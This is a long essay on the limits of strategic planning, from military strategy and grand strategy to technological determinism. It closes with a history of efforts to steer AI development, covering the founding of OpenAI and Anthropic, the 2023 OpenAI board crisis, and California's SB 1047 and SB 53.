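Walling observes that Betts had almost reinvented the doctrine named after Colin Powell, the senior American general during the 1991 Gulf War. Powell wanted the United States to fight only for important interests, and then with overwhelming force. Walling objects that moderate threats may need something between overwhelming force and doing nothing. For example, drone strikes or special forces may be a better response to a terrorist group that plots attacks from a remote valley. He admits that these flexible responses can turn into half-measures.

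Betts's own test is whether an aim can be achieved in part. Killing a skilled bomb maker may prevent some attacks even if his group survives, so a government that wants fewer attacks can gain something from limited force. If it wants to destroy the group, the same strikes may achieve very little. The military historian Hew Strachan, in *Strategy in Theory; Strategy in Practice*, complains that politicians have used drones and special forces as tactical fixes for strategic problems. Walling is right that limited force can be useful, but a government that uses it has to settle for a limited result.

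### How good a strategy has to be

Colin Gray, a strategist who advised the British and American governments, accepted much of the skeptic's case and still defended strategy. In *Strategy* (Gray, 2012), he describes matching military effort to political aims as educated guesswork. In 1999 NATO expected Serbia to give in after about four days of bombing. It took 78 days, and Gray notes that nobody is entirely certain why Serbia gave in when it did. He also thinks decisions to go to war often depend less on estimates of military strength than on how much risk the most influential politician will tolerate.

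Gray answers the skeptic that a strategy only has to be good enough to compete with the enemy's, not brilliant. In *Schools for Strategy* (2009), he adds that better troops, equipment or generals can make up for an uninspired plan.

Gray uses the American war against Japan as an example. The United States never really settled on a main line of attack, so it advanced through both New Guinea and the central Pacific and also threatened Japan by air from China. This broke the usual rule that an army should concentrate its effort, but the Americans had enough ships and aircraft to do it, while the Japanese couldn't defend everywhere at once. Gray thinks the Americans' indecision probably helped them, because the Japanese couldn't tell where the main threat lay.

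Wirtz makes a similar point about Mao Zedong's armies. Mao's opponents in the Chinese civil war were poor at fighting, but many people took his victory as proof that his methods were unstoppable. When his troops met competent American units in Korea, they suffered terrible losses, although they pushed those units out of the North.

We should therefore expect a low overall success rate even if strategy works. In *What to Expect of the Strategist*, Milevski (2022) estimates that strategists succeed less than half the time, because each winner has a loser and some winners gain less than they spend. He calls failure endemic to strategy because each side is trying to defeat the other, but he denies that every strategy must fail.

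This defense works better for winning than for achieving political aims. Iraq and Iran fought from 1980 to 1988, lost hundreds of thousands of people, and ended with roughly the same border. A strategy good enough to beat an army, as the American strategy did in Iraq in 2003, may be far from good enough to build a government.

In *Thoughts on Colin Gray's Strategy Bridge*, the historian Williamson Murray (2014) recalls that he and Allan Millett concluded from their study of military effectiveness that tactical skill can't rescue a country with the wrong strategy. They also concluded that a country with a sound strategy can repair its tactical weaknesses if it has enough time. The German general Erich Ludendorff said of his March 1918 offensive that his army would punch a hole in the enemy line and then see what happened. The army did break through the line, but Germany still lost the war.

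Murray admits exceptions, and the clearest is from 1940. He thinks Britain and France had a strategy that could have won a long war, but they did little fighting before the spring, and Germany defeated France before that strategy could work.

Gray concedes that a government can't know whether its strategy is good enough before trying it, so his standard is little help in choosing between two plans. It is more useful for deciding when to stop planning, because a planner who knows he is guessing has less reason to spend months refining the details.

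### Plans that nobody carries out

Strachan distinguishes strategy in theory, which concerns what wars have in common, from strategy in practice, which must fit the particulars of one war. Ferdinand Foch had served in the French army for forty years and lectured on war at its staff college, but had never seen action when the First World War began. By the time he commanded the Allied armies in 1918, he had concluded that study was only a preparation and a commander had to adapt his plans to circumstances.

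Peacetime planners face the same difficulty. Britain's defense review of 1997–98 prepared for short interventions overseas and emphasized aircraft carriers and combat aircraft. Within a few years British troops were fighting long land campaigns in Afghanistan and Iraq, and the government was urgently buying armored vehicles and drones. The allies' aims in Afghanistan also kept shifting between defeating al-Qaeda, overthrowing the Taliban and building a working state, and military planners had to start again each time.

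Strachan still thinks theory is worth learning, for reasons he takes from the British naval writer Julian Corbett. In 1911 Corbett wrote that theory can "determine the normal", which makes it easier to discuss why a particular case needs a different approach. Corbett had also seen officers go along with a minister's bad plan because they lacked the words to explain what was wrong with it.

A plan can be useful in the same way even if events make it obsolete. In the example of the three bridges, when the neighbor's cabinet sends the raiders better weapons, a planner who wrote down his assumptions will know which one was wrong, while a government that bombed the bridges without a plan will know only that the raids continued.

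But adaptation needs some continuity. Milevski warns that strategy that consists entirely of adapting policies over time is no different from ordinary politics. Much of the argument over grand strategy is about how much of a plan has to stay fixed.

### Does a state need a grand strategy?

A grand strategy is a state's overall plan for its security, covering diplomacy, alliances and the economy as well as the armed forces. Because it may have to last for decades, skeptics have even more reason to doubt it than to doubt a plan for one war.

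The political scientists David Edelstein and Ronald Krebs argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2015 that the United States should stop looking for a grand strategy. They thought the world was too unpredictable and the American government too divided for one to work. They also argued that the search does harm, because officials who write grand strategies exaggerate threats and take on too many commitments. They wanted the government to judge each problem on its own terms.

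In *Why Grand Strategy Still Matters in a World of Chaos*, published in The National Interest, Hal Brands and Patrick Porter replied that Edelstein and Krebs had confused grand strategy with the official documents Washington produces. Brands and Porter see grand strategy as a set of core ideas that helps leaders improvise, much as a shared key lets jazz musicians improvise together. Franklin Roosevelt had a few such ideas in the Second World War, including defeating Germany first and relying on American wealth and technology more than on manpower.

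Brands and Porter also rejected the view that American power and liberal culture, rather than strategy, explain the country's successes. The United States had both in 1919 but withdrew from Europe, whereas after 1945 its leaders chose to stay. This comparison is good evidence that leaders had a choice, but weaker evidence that a grand strategy made the difference, because American leaders in 1945 were also responding to the presence of the Soviet army in the middle of Germany.

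Their most practical argument is that a government has to decide which weapons to buy long before it knows which crises it will face, because an advanced weapon can take decades to develop. It can't judge each crisis separately when the same ships and aircraft have to serve in all of them. But a government's guess can be wrong even when it has no choice but to make one, as Britain's experience after 1998 shows.

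The looser definition of grand strategy also makes it hard to test whether having one helps, because nearly every government has a grand strategy if any consistent outlook counts. Brands and Porter even say that Edelstein and Krebs have one, because they want the United States to avoid peripheral interventions. Brands had set a more demanding standard in *What Good Is Grand Strategy?* (2014), a study of American presidents from Truman to George W. Bush. According to a summary by Classics of Strategy, he found grand strategy extremely difficult but essential to attempt.

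Betts, who had defended the possibility of military strategy, was much less impressed by grand strategy. In *The Grandiosity of Grand Strategy* (2019), he argued that scholars exaggerate its importance and how closely governments follow one. Daniel Drezner, Krebs and Randall Schweller argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020 that the conditions for an American grand strategy had disappeared, because power was more widely spread, Americans disagreed about their country's role, and a new president was likely to reverse the last one's policies. They recommended taking small steps and giving more authority to officials close to each problem.

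The historian Francis Gavin and the former deputy secretary of state James Steinberg replied in the same magazine that complexity makes a guiding plan more necessary. A government facing a dozen problems at once needs a way to decide which to deal with first.

Gavin and Steinberg's argument is strongest for setting priorities, which requires less foresight than a detailed plan. "Germany first" helped the Allies decide where to send scarce ships and troops without predicting how the war would go. Small steps by separate offices can also interfere with one another, as the coastal raids and the naval patrol off North Vietnam did in 1964. Still, the wrong priority can do more harm than none, and Drezner and his coauthors have good reason to doubt that a divided country will keep to the right one.

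### Strategies that form along the way

Some scholars of government and business think good strategies often develop through a series of adjustments. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), Charles Lindblom compared two ways of making policy. In one, which he called the root method, an official lists his goals, ranks them, examines every possible policy and picks the best. Lindblom thought this was impossible for complex problems, because nobody has the necessary information and people don't know how to rank their goals in the abstract.

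An official using the branch method compares only a few policies that differ slightly from the existing one. He tries one, sees what happens and adjusts. He can predict the effect of a small change from the effects of earlier ones, so he doesn't need a theory that explains the whole problem. People with different goals can also agree on the next step. One legislator may support a peacekeeping mission to protect refugees and another to please an ally, and neither has to persuade the other to share his goal.

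Yehezkel Dror objected in 1964 that changing policy in small steps works only if current policy is fairly satisfactory and the problem isn't changing much. A government whose army is about to collapse can't save it by adjusting last year's budget by 2 percent.

The management scholars Henry Mintzberg and James Waters made the idea more exact in *Of Strategies, Deliberate and Emergent* (1985). They defined a strategy as a pattern in a stream of actions, so an organization could have one without planning it. A strategy is deliberate to the extent that people intended the pattern beforehand, and emergent to the extent that they did not. They thought strategies were rarely purely one or the other. For instance, a leader may set broad limits and let subordinates decide what to do within them.

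Honda's entry into the American motorcycle market is a famous example. According to interviews that Richard Pascale published in 1984, Honda's managers arrived in Los Angeles in 1959 hoping to sell larger motorcycles, but these broke down because Americans rode farther and faster than the Japanese. The managers had been running errands on Honda's small 50cc bikes, which attracted attention, and they reluctantly began to sell those instead, with huge success.

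An earlier report by the Boston Consulting Group had credited Honda's success to the low costs it achieved by making motorcycles in very large numbers for the Japanese market. Both accounts can be true. The managers discovered by accident what Americans would buy, but they could take advantage of this because Honda had already built an efficient business at home.

Ionut Popescu applied the idea to American foreign policy in *Emergent Strategy and Grand Strategy* (2017). He asked whether presidents since Truman had achieved their successes by following a long-term design or by learning and adjusting as they went. He concluded that learning and adjustment explained many of the successes better.

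The same history can support either view. Kennan's original idea of containment relied mainly on economic and political means. After North Korea invaded the South in 1950, the United States roughly tripled its military spending and sent more divisions to Europe, and Kennan disliked how military the policy had become. Readers can see a design in the steady aim of resisting Soviet expansion, or adaptation in the changing methods.

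A study of successes also can't show how often adaptation goes wrong. Betts and Leslie Gelb argued in *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979) that successive presidents mostly did the minimum they thought necessary to avoid losing. Each step adjusted the last, and the United States ended up in a large war it didn't know how to win. Lindblom's method depends on people being willing to reverse a step that fails, but these presidents found it easier to add another step.

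### Framing problems or solving them

Contributors to *Military Strategy Magazine* recently debated how much strategists should try to achieve. Jules Gaspard and M.L.R. Smith argued that strategists should frame problems, meaning work out what kind of problem a government faces, but should not promise to solve them. They thought solutions tend to create new problems. Containment, for example, helped hold back the Soviet Union but also led to American involvement in Vietnam.

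Andrew Carr (2025), in *Strategy for a Complex Age*, replies that Kennan openly opposed the Vietnam War, so his framing of the problem was hardly to blame for the war. Carr accepts that every strategy has bad side effects, but thinks we should judge a strategy by whether its benefits outweigh them. He considers avoiding a nuclear war with the Soviet Union a very large benefit.

He did concede that he had paid too little attention to the order in which a government tackles its problems. The Allies could not invade France until they had made the Atlantic safer for shipping, won control of the air and learned to land an army on a defended coast. If they had tried to solve the main problem first, they would probably have failed.

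Carr's strongest argument is that strategists can't find out whether they have framed a problem correctly until someone acts. In a complex situation, other people's reactions provide information that no amount of study could. He thinks that during the 2010s, Americans often analyzed China's gradual advances in the South China Sea instead of acting.

But some actions do great harm in the course of teaching something. MacArthur's advance to the Yalu showed that China would intervene in force, but it ended in a disastrous retreat, and he could have learned much of the same thing from his Chinese prisoners. Acting in order to learn is most attractive when a government can recover from being wrong and try again.

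### What a second try is worth

The plan with eight steps, each 90 percent likely to succeed, has a 43 percent chance of working if every step has to succeed the first time. Suppose the planner can retry any failed step once, again with a 90 percent chance of success. A step now fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so the whole plan works 92 percent of the time (0.99⁸).

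The longer plan with second tries therefore works more often than the three-step plan without them, which works 73 percent of the time. The planner usually won't need most of his second tries, because on average fewer than one of the eight steps will fail on the first attempt (8 × 0.1 = 0.8). But he doesn't know which step will fail, so he needs spare time, troops or money for all of them.

The benefit shrinks quickly if the conditions are less favorable.

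| Plan, with a 90 percent chance for each first attempt | Chance that it works |
|---|---|
| Eight steps, no second tries | 43% |
| Three steps, no second tries | 73% |
| Eight steps, one equally good second try at each | 92% |
| The same, but half of all failures come to light too late to try again | 64% |
| The same, but second tries succeed only 30 percent of the time | 56% |
| The same, but two of the eight steps allow no second try | 76% |

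Planners can't correct a failure until they notice it. In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition's air planners learned after two weeks that they seemed to be doing little damage to the Republican Guard, early enough to change their methods. Some of the worst consequences of arming the Afghan guerrillas took more than a decade to appear, and by then the program was over.

A second try is also worth less when it is likely to fail for the same reason as the first. Pilots who can't find a target on Monday because of clouds may find it on Tuesday. But if North Vietnam's leaders were willing to accept almost any loss to unify their country, a second series of raids was likely to fail too. An enemy can also prepare before the second try, as the Ottomans did at Gallipoli between the naval attack in March 1915 and the landings in April.

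The steps may also share a weakness. Suppose all eight depend on a neighboring power staying neutral, and the plan fails if it doesn't. If the chance of neutrality is 80 percent, the plan will work only 74 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.92), even with a second try at every step. Checking whether the neighbor is likely to stay neutral may then be more useful than adding spare capacity to any single step.

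Some steps can't be repeated. Germany could not undo its invasion of Belgium once Britain had entered the war. A planner can sometimes postpone such a step until he has learned from the reversible ones, or replace it with one he can call off, like the naval attack at Gallipoli. If he can do neither, the plan is no more likely to succeed than that one step, so a step with a 50 percent chance of working limits the whole plan to 50 percent at best, even with second tries at the other seven.

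## Is the course of AI fixed whatever anyone decides?

The skeptics discussed so far all accept that leaders' choices change what happens. Betts's skeptic thinks a war has large effects but doubts they will be the ones its planners wanted. Another kind of skeptic thinks choices hardly change the result.

This view is common in arguments about technology, where scholars call it technological determinism. Determinists think technology develops along a largely fixed path and shapes society more than people's choices do. Some of them apply this to the AI transition, the period in which AI systems come to do most of the work that now depends on human abilities, and society changes with it. If they are right, nobody can steer that transition. To steer it, someone's actions would have to move its outcome toward a chosen aim, roughly as they intended.

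The two kinds of skeptic can't both be right about the same outcome, because if a small change can redirect a war, its course was not fixed. They could be right about different outcomes, since the arrival of a technology might be nearly certain while its effects on politics are unpredictable. If the course of a technology is fixed, people who can't change it may still be able to predict it and prepare.

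### The case for a fixed path

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will invent roughly the same things in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. They write that, to a first approximation, "the future course of civilization has already been fixed" by physical limits and economic incentives. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which reaches the bottom whatever barriers people put in its way. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there.

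Part of their evidence is that people often invent the same thing separately at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminum. A German engineer and a British one each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876.

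Separate civilizations also arrived at similar technologies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed apart for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farms, cities laid out in grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and his coauthors conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

They add that governments have repeatedly failed to hold back useful technologies. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, and gave up within five years as the software spread over the internet. Countries have limited nuclear power, but only because coal, oil and gas do the same job. But many countries built nuclear weapons, which have no substitute.

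The essay then applies this to AI, arguing that companies that replace workers will outcompete companies that only give them better tools. A person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms, and the same reasoning applies to almost every job. The essay adds that a country that refuses AI will fall far behind the rest. Barnett and colleagues therefore think full automation is inevitable.

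### Inventors who can replace one another

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that single inventors matter less than their biographers think. Suppose ten teams are trying to build the same thing, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of succeeding within a decade. The chance that at least one succeeds is 89 percent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If one team gives up, the chance falls only to 87 percent. If five give up, it falls to 67 percent, and if all ten give up, it falls to zero.

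An engineer on one of these teams can truthfully say that quitting would make almost no difference, but the ten teams together still control the outcome. Real teams are also not independent. Hall and Héroult both relied on electricity that had only recently become cheap, and anything that kept it expensive would have delayed them both.

The similarities between civilizations are weaker evidence. In *Technocalvinism*, named after John Calvin's doctrine of predestination, Luke Drago points out that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. The Maya built raised roads, one more than 60 miles long, but had no carts. Some historians attribute this to a lack of animals to pull carts. Drago replies that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. He has a stake in the argument too, because his company, Workshop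 Labs, builds AI meant to help workers instead of replacing them.

A determinist could answer that the wheel did eventually reach Mexico, or that it gave no great advantage in steep country. Drago thinks such answers make the theory impossible to test, because no event could count against it if determinists can always say that a neglected technology wasn't decisive or that a delay was only temporary.

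This criticism is fair unless determinists say in advance which technologies are decisive and how soon they will arrive. Barnett and his coauthors partly do this by limiting their claim to technologies with "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages." But this claim is much narrower than saying the whole course of civilization is fixed, and they also have to show that full automation is one of these technologies.

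### Competition and the loss of choice

People can prefer a less efficient way of doing something, so determinists need to explain why the efficient way wins. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, offered an explanation in 2015 that he calls military–economic adaptationism.

Dafoe told 80,000 Hours, a podcast about careers and global problems, that military and economic competition forces groups to adopt new technologies, even though, as the saying goes, a technology opens a door but doesn't force anyone through it. Most groups can ignore a new technology until one group uses it to become richer or stronger. The others then have to adopt it too or risk losing their land, markets or independence to that group.

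His main example is Japan. In the early 17th century the Tokugawa government brought gunmaking under central control and paid gunsmiths not to make guns. Dafoe says the country lost the technology, which is an overstatement, since farmers kept using guns against animals. But Japan did not keep up with European weapons for about 200 years. In 1853 the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated their cannons, and promised to return the next year with more ships. Within 15 years a revolution had overthrown the Tokugawa, and the new government set out to learn all it could from Western industry.

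The example also shows how much choice people can have before competition reaches them. Largely because the sea protected them, several generations of Japanese lived under a policy that a strict determinist would call impossible. The people of Mesoamerica likewise had no neighbors with carts until the Spanish came.

Dafoe uses his theory to explain why historians disagree. Those who study a single invention see people arguing and making decisions, while those who study centuries see steady trends. Both can be right, because different forces can shape short-term events and long-term trends. For instance, local authorities and companies ran Britain's electricity system, an arrangement that suited the country's politics, until war made its inefficiency too expensive.

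Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, support part of this theory. They argue that countries adopt foreign technology faster when states compete more intensely, because their leaders fear attack or coercion. Their argument explains how fast technologies spread better than it explains which ones people invent. It also implies that governments could slow the spread of a technology by making one another feel safer.

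The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that determinists leave out people's ability to act together. He grants that humanity is badly coordinated now, but thinks it is slowly becoming more capable of deliberate action, and that a civilization with that ability could choose among technologies.

That could easily take a century, which would be too slow for a technology arriving now. But in the example of the ten teams, an agreement about AI would need only those teams, not all of humanity. Because training the most advanced AI systems takes enormous numbers of specialized chips, far fewer groups can do it than could copy an encryption program in the 1990s. The number will grow as computing gets cheaper. Dafoe thinks that once computing is cheap enough, any doctoral student can stumble on a breakthrough, so an agreement becomes harder to reach the longer people wait.

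### When people believe that something is inevitable

Claims that technology is racing toward a fixed destination are much older than AI. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces them to the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams proposed a law of acceleration based on the doubling of coal production, and he later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

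In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that superhuman machines were certain to come, although nobody could yet say how. Ten years later he added that people would do whatever it took to build them first. The inventor Ray Kurzweil agreed that each technology eventually levels off but argued that a faster one always replaces it, so overall progress keeps accelerating.

One of Kurzweil's critics, Theodore Modis, thinks progress as a whole will level off too. His own forecasts show how hard it is to know when. In 2005 he expected internet use to level off at about 72 percent of the population, but in the United States it has passed 90 percent. Fisher and Severini conclude that both sides rely on assumptions about history that technical knowledge can't settle.

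Recent progress in AI has been very fast, which fits Kurzweil's view better than Modis's, but the speed doesn't show that nobody could have prevented that progress. Drago points out that Google chose to publish the design behind today's language models, and that OpenAI began as a nonprofit with donors who expected no return. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds that decisions like these are missing from two essays about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. Both essays present AGI as the next stage of a process thousands of years old.

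Fisher and Severini also warn that believing AI's course is fixed puts pressure on companies and countries to reach advanced AI first. Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets an outcome worth 10. If both race, each gets 4. If only one races, it gets 7 and the other gets 0.

A company that sees an 80 percent chance that its rival will slow down should slow down too, because slowing down is worth 8 on average and racing is worth 6.4. If it sees only a 30 percent chance, it should race, because racing is worth 4.9 and slowing down is worth 3. Two companies with the same interests will therefore race or slow down depending on what each expects of the other, and they will race if both are told that the race is inevitable.

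The belief matters only because racing alone is worth less than slowing down together. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 7, each company would do better by racing, whatever it expected the other to do. Vinge and the founders of Mechanize assume that AI has payoffs like these. They may be right, but nobody can work out the payoffs from the technology alone, because they also depend on how dangerous the companies think AI is and on what governments would do to a company that raced.

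### Nuclear weapons and human cloning

Barnett and his coauthors call nuclear weapons the true test of whether humanity can control a technology. Governments failed to prevent their development. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States did, and the two countries went on to build tens of thousands.

In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today only nine do. South Africa built six bombs and took them apart. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan all began working toward nuclear weapons and then stopped. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, and no one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

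Much of this is consistent with determinism, because many countries that could have built a bomb had American protection as a substitute. But governments created that substitute deliberately, through alliances, and backed it with a treaty and inspections. If people can restrain a technology whenever a good substitute exists, and governments can sometimes create one, people have more control than the essay allows.

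Renewable energy is a civilian example. Drago notes that governments subsidized wind and solar power for years before either could compete with coal, as both now do. This has done much more to change how countries produce new electricity than to stop them from burning fossil fuels.

Human cloning is a harder case for the determinist. Scottish scientists announced the first clone of an adult mammal, Dolly the sheep, in 1997. Many countries then banned the cloning of people, and there is still no confirmed case of a cloned baby. The technique kept developing despite the bans. Companies clone pets and livestock, American researchers made cloned human embryos in 2013 to obtain stem cells, and a Chinese laboratory cloned monkeys a few years later.

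Barnett and colleagues admit that cloning looks like a real exception, but reply that it would take many decades to give a country any advantage, so one generation of restraint is weak evidence about technologies that bring benefits quickly. I think this reply is good. A government that cloned its best scientists would have to wait about 25 years for the children to start work, and most people find the idea repellent anyway. AI companies, by contrast, can earn money from a new model within weeks.

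Still, if governments could hold back the most dangerous uses of AI for a generation, as they have held back human cloning, most of the people now working on AI would have retired by the end of it, even though a determinist might call this a mere delay.

### Whether, when, in what order, in what form and under whose control

To say that a technology is inevitable can mean several things, and the evidence for them is not equally good.

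| Question | What Barnett and colleagues hold | A case where choices made a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it arrives | Fixed, if it brings a quick and overwhelming advantage | Human cloning, so far |
| When it arrives | People can hasten or delay it | Modern weapons in Japan |
| In what order | Roughly fixed | The moon landing |
| In what form | Roughly fixed | Electric refrigerators |
| Under whose control | Not discussed | Nuclear weapons |

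The essay leaves timing open. It says that the only real choice is "whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or wait for others, and that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible." It even argues for speed, on the grounds that automation will bring medical cures sooner. Drago thinks it inconsistent to recruit people for something inevitable, as Marx did when he called for a revolution that he also considered a law of history. But the founders of Mechanize can reply that they are recruiting people to make it happen sooner, which makes sense only if the timing is not fixed.

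Delay can also matter a great deal. Suppose a ban has a 2 percent chance of collapsing each year. It will almost certainly fail eventually, since its chance of lasting 200 years is under 2 percent, but it will last 50 years on average. A ban with a 20 percent chance of collapsing each year will last 5 years on average. Both bans only delay the inevitable, but describing them that way omits the expected length of the delay, which is what a government would most want to know.

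The order of inventions is partly fixed, because some need others first. Nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses. But engineers could have designed seat belts before cars, as Dafoe observes, and in principle people can develop a safeguard before the danger it protects against. Drago's example is the American moon program, which put people on the moon long before any market would have paid for it. Dafoe is less hopeful about changing the order on purpose, because someone has to find two workable paths, and anyone who can reliably spot even one can make a fortune.

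People seem to have more choice over the form a technology takes, at least for a while. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* says electric refrigerators beat gas ones because of the electricity industry's influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues more broadly that institutions and interests shape technologies as they develop, so strong determinism doesn't fit much of history. Dafoe suspects that stories like the refrigerator one are often exaggerated, because the winning design was usually cheaper or better. Refrigerators are also an easy case for this argument, since choosing gas ones would not have put a country at a military disadvantage.

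The main argument about the form AI will take is whether it will replace workers or assist them. Drago hopes that tools for workers will improve faster, because they have more customers and so give their makers more chances to learn what works. He wrote in 2025, when AI agents were unreliable. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the tools he favors have less time to catch on than he expected. Neither side can yet show which kind of AI would prevail if companies invested equally in both.

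Simultaneous invention provides the least guidance about control. It mattered little to telephone users whether Bell or Gray got the patent, but it would have mattered a great deal if Germany had built the first atomic bomb. A delay of a few years can affect control by changing who gets there first. *Human agency at stake*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that its inevitability is what takes away people's power over their lives.

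*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to the founders of Mechanize, reaches a similar position while agreeing with much of their theory. The writer thinks a society's way of producing things, even whether its farmers grow rice or wheat, explains a lot about it. But the writer also points out that some water has sat in glaciers for a million years without reaching the sea, and that the Amish still live without much of modern technology. The writer sees determinism as a reason to worry about AI, because governments that no longer need their citizens' work may stop treating them well.

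The writer's best example is the British Empire, which was too large for Britain to hold forever. The United States won independence through war, Canada and Australia gained it slowly and peacefully, and India's came with a partition that displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Someone in 1900 could have correctly predicted that British rule in India would end, but people in 1947 could still have saved many lives by ending it differently.

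## What happened when people tried to steer AI?

Since 2015, people have tried to change who builds advanced AI, how carefully they build it and who can use it. They have founded companies, fired a chief executive, passed laws and blocked sales. Each attempt had an effect, but not always the intended one.

### Founding companies to make AI safer

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, feared that Google would build AGI first and control it alone. Google had bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014. In an email to Musk that later came out in a lawsuit, Altman wrote that humanity was almost certain to develop AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first.

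In 2021 Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI, partly over disagreements about safety, and founded Anthropic. They planned to build some of the most advanced models so they could study the dangers and show rivals that a careful company could succeed.

Both companies were following much the same strategy. People who worried about AI would build a leading company and learn how to make AI safe, then rivals would copy what they learned, and AI would arrive more safely than it otherwise would have. The first step went better than almost anyone expected.

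In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, the philosopher Émile Torres argues that nobody has done more to speed up the race to AGI than the people who fear it. DeepMind's founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke in 2010 at a conference that Eliezer Yudkowsky, now the best-known person warning of AI catastrophe, had helped start. Afterward Hassabis asked the investor Peter Thiel, another founder of the conference, for money, and Thiel offered $1.85 million. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who considers AI the biggest risk of the century, invested in DeepMind the next year. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. Torres thinks there would probably be no race without these people.

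OpenAI was a precaution against Google, and Anthropic was partly a precaution against OpenAI, but each gave the others one more competitor. If Torres is right, the companies resemble Japan's precautions in the 1930s, which Jervis used as an example of feedback.

The journalist Karen Hao describes one such effect in *Empire of AI* (2025). While Amodei was at OpenAI, he argued that the company should enlarge its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, so that it would have time to make them safe before anyone else caught up. But the results showed other laboratories what large models could do. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after Amodei had left, Google treated it as an emergency and reorganized its AI research to catch up.

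OpenAI's founders reply that someone would have built these systems anyway. They have some evidence. Google researchers published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and by 2021 Google had a capable chatbot it had not released. Without OpenAI, then, a delay of a few years seems more likely than a delay of decades.

But this reply assumes that the founders were replaceable as builders of AI and hard to replace as a source of caution. Both could be true, but each needs its own evidence. As evidence of its caution, Anthropic can point out that it trained its first Claude model in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and held it back. In September 2023 it published a policy that required stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months. The founders had planned for rivals to copy their safety practices,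 although governments were also asking companies for such policies at the time.

The founders wanted to be ahead and also to avoid a race. The plan ran into trouble because a company that leads gives its rivals a reason to go faster.

### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

OpenAI had prepared for the possibility of its leaders going wrong. By 2023 it had a business that sold AI, but a nonprofit board controlled it and owed its duty to OpenAI's mission rather than to investors. The board could dismiss the chief executive for any reason.

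On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who made the decision, later said that the board had learned from Twitter about the release of ChatGPT.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless Altman came back. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in the company, offered to hire them all. Many employees were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale at risk. The board asked Anthropic about a merger, and Anthropic declined. Within five days the board had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, including Toner, gave up their seats.

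Schelling's remark that brute force can accomplish only what requires no collaboration applies here. The directors could remove Altman on their own, but they needed hundreds of employees, whom they had told almost nothing, to keep working under his successor. Toner explained that they kept the plan secret because they expected Altman to undermine them if he heard about it. That secrecy let them remove him, but it was also part of why they failed to get the employees to work for his successor.

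OpenAI's board may not have been trying to slow AI down when it removed Altman. A law firm reviewed the decision for OpenAI and, according to the company's summary, found that the cause was a loss of trust, not concern about safety or the pace of development. The firm also found that the board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

The board did badly even at the narrower aim of having a chief executive it could oversee. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganized its business as a more conventional company, in which the nonprofit owned about 26 percent but kept the power to appoint directors. Altman's dismissal had a large effect, most of it contrary to what the directors wanted.

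### California's two bills

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to prevent AI from causing catastrophes such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from an attack on critical infrastructure. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The legislature passed it after Wiener had weakened it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. He objected that it singled out models for their size and cost, and argued that a small model used for something dangerous could do more harm.

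Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended that the state start by requiring companies to disclose more. Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, along those lines. Newsom signed it exactly one year after his veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Company must write one and publish a redacted version | Company must publish one and follow it |
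| Duty to take reasonable care against catastrophe | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audit | Required from 2026 | Not required |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Largest penalty | 10 percent of the model's computing bill, then 30 percent for later violations | $1 million per violation |

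For a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $100 million to $1 million.

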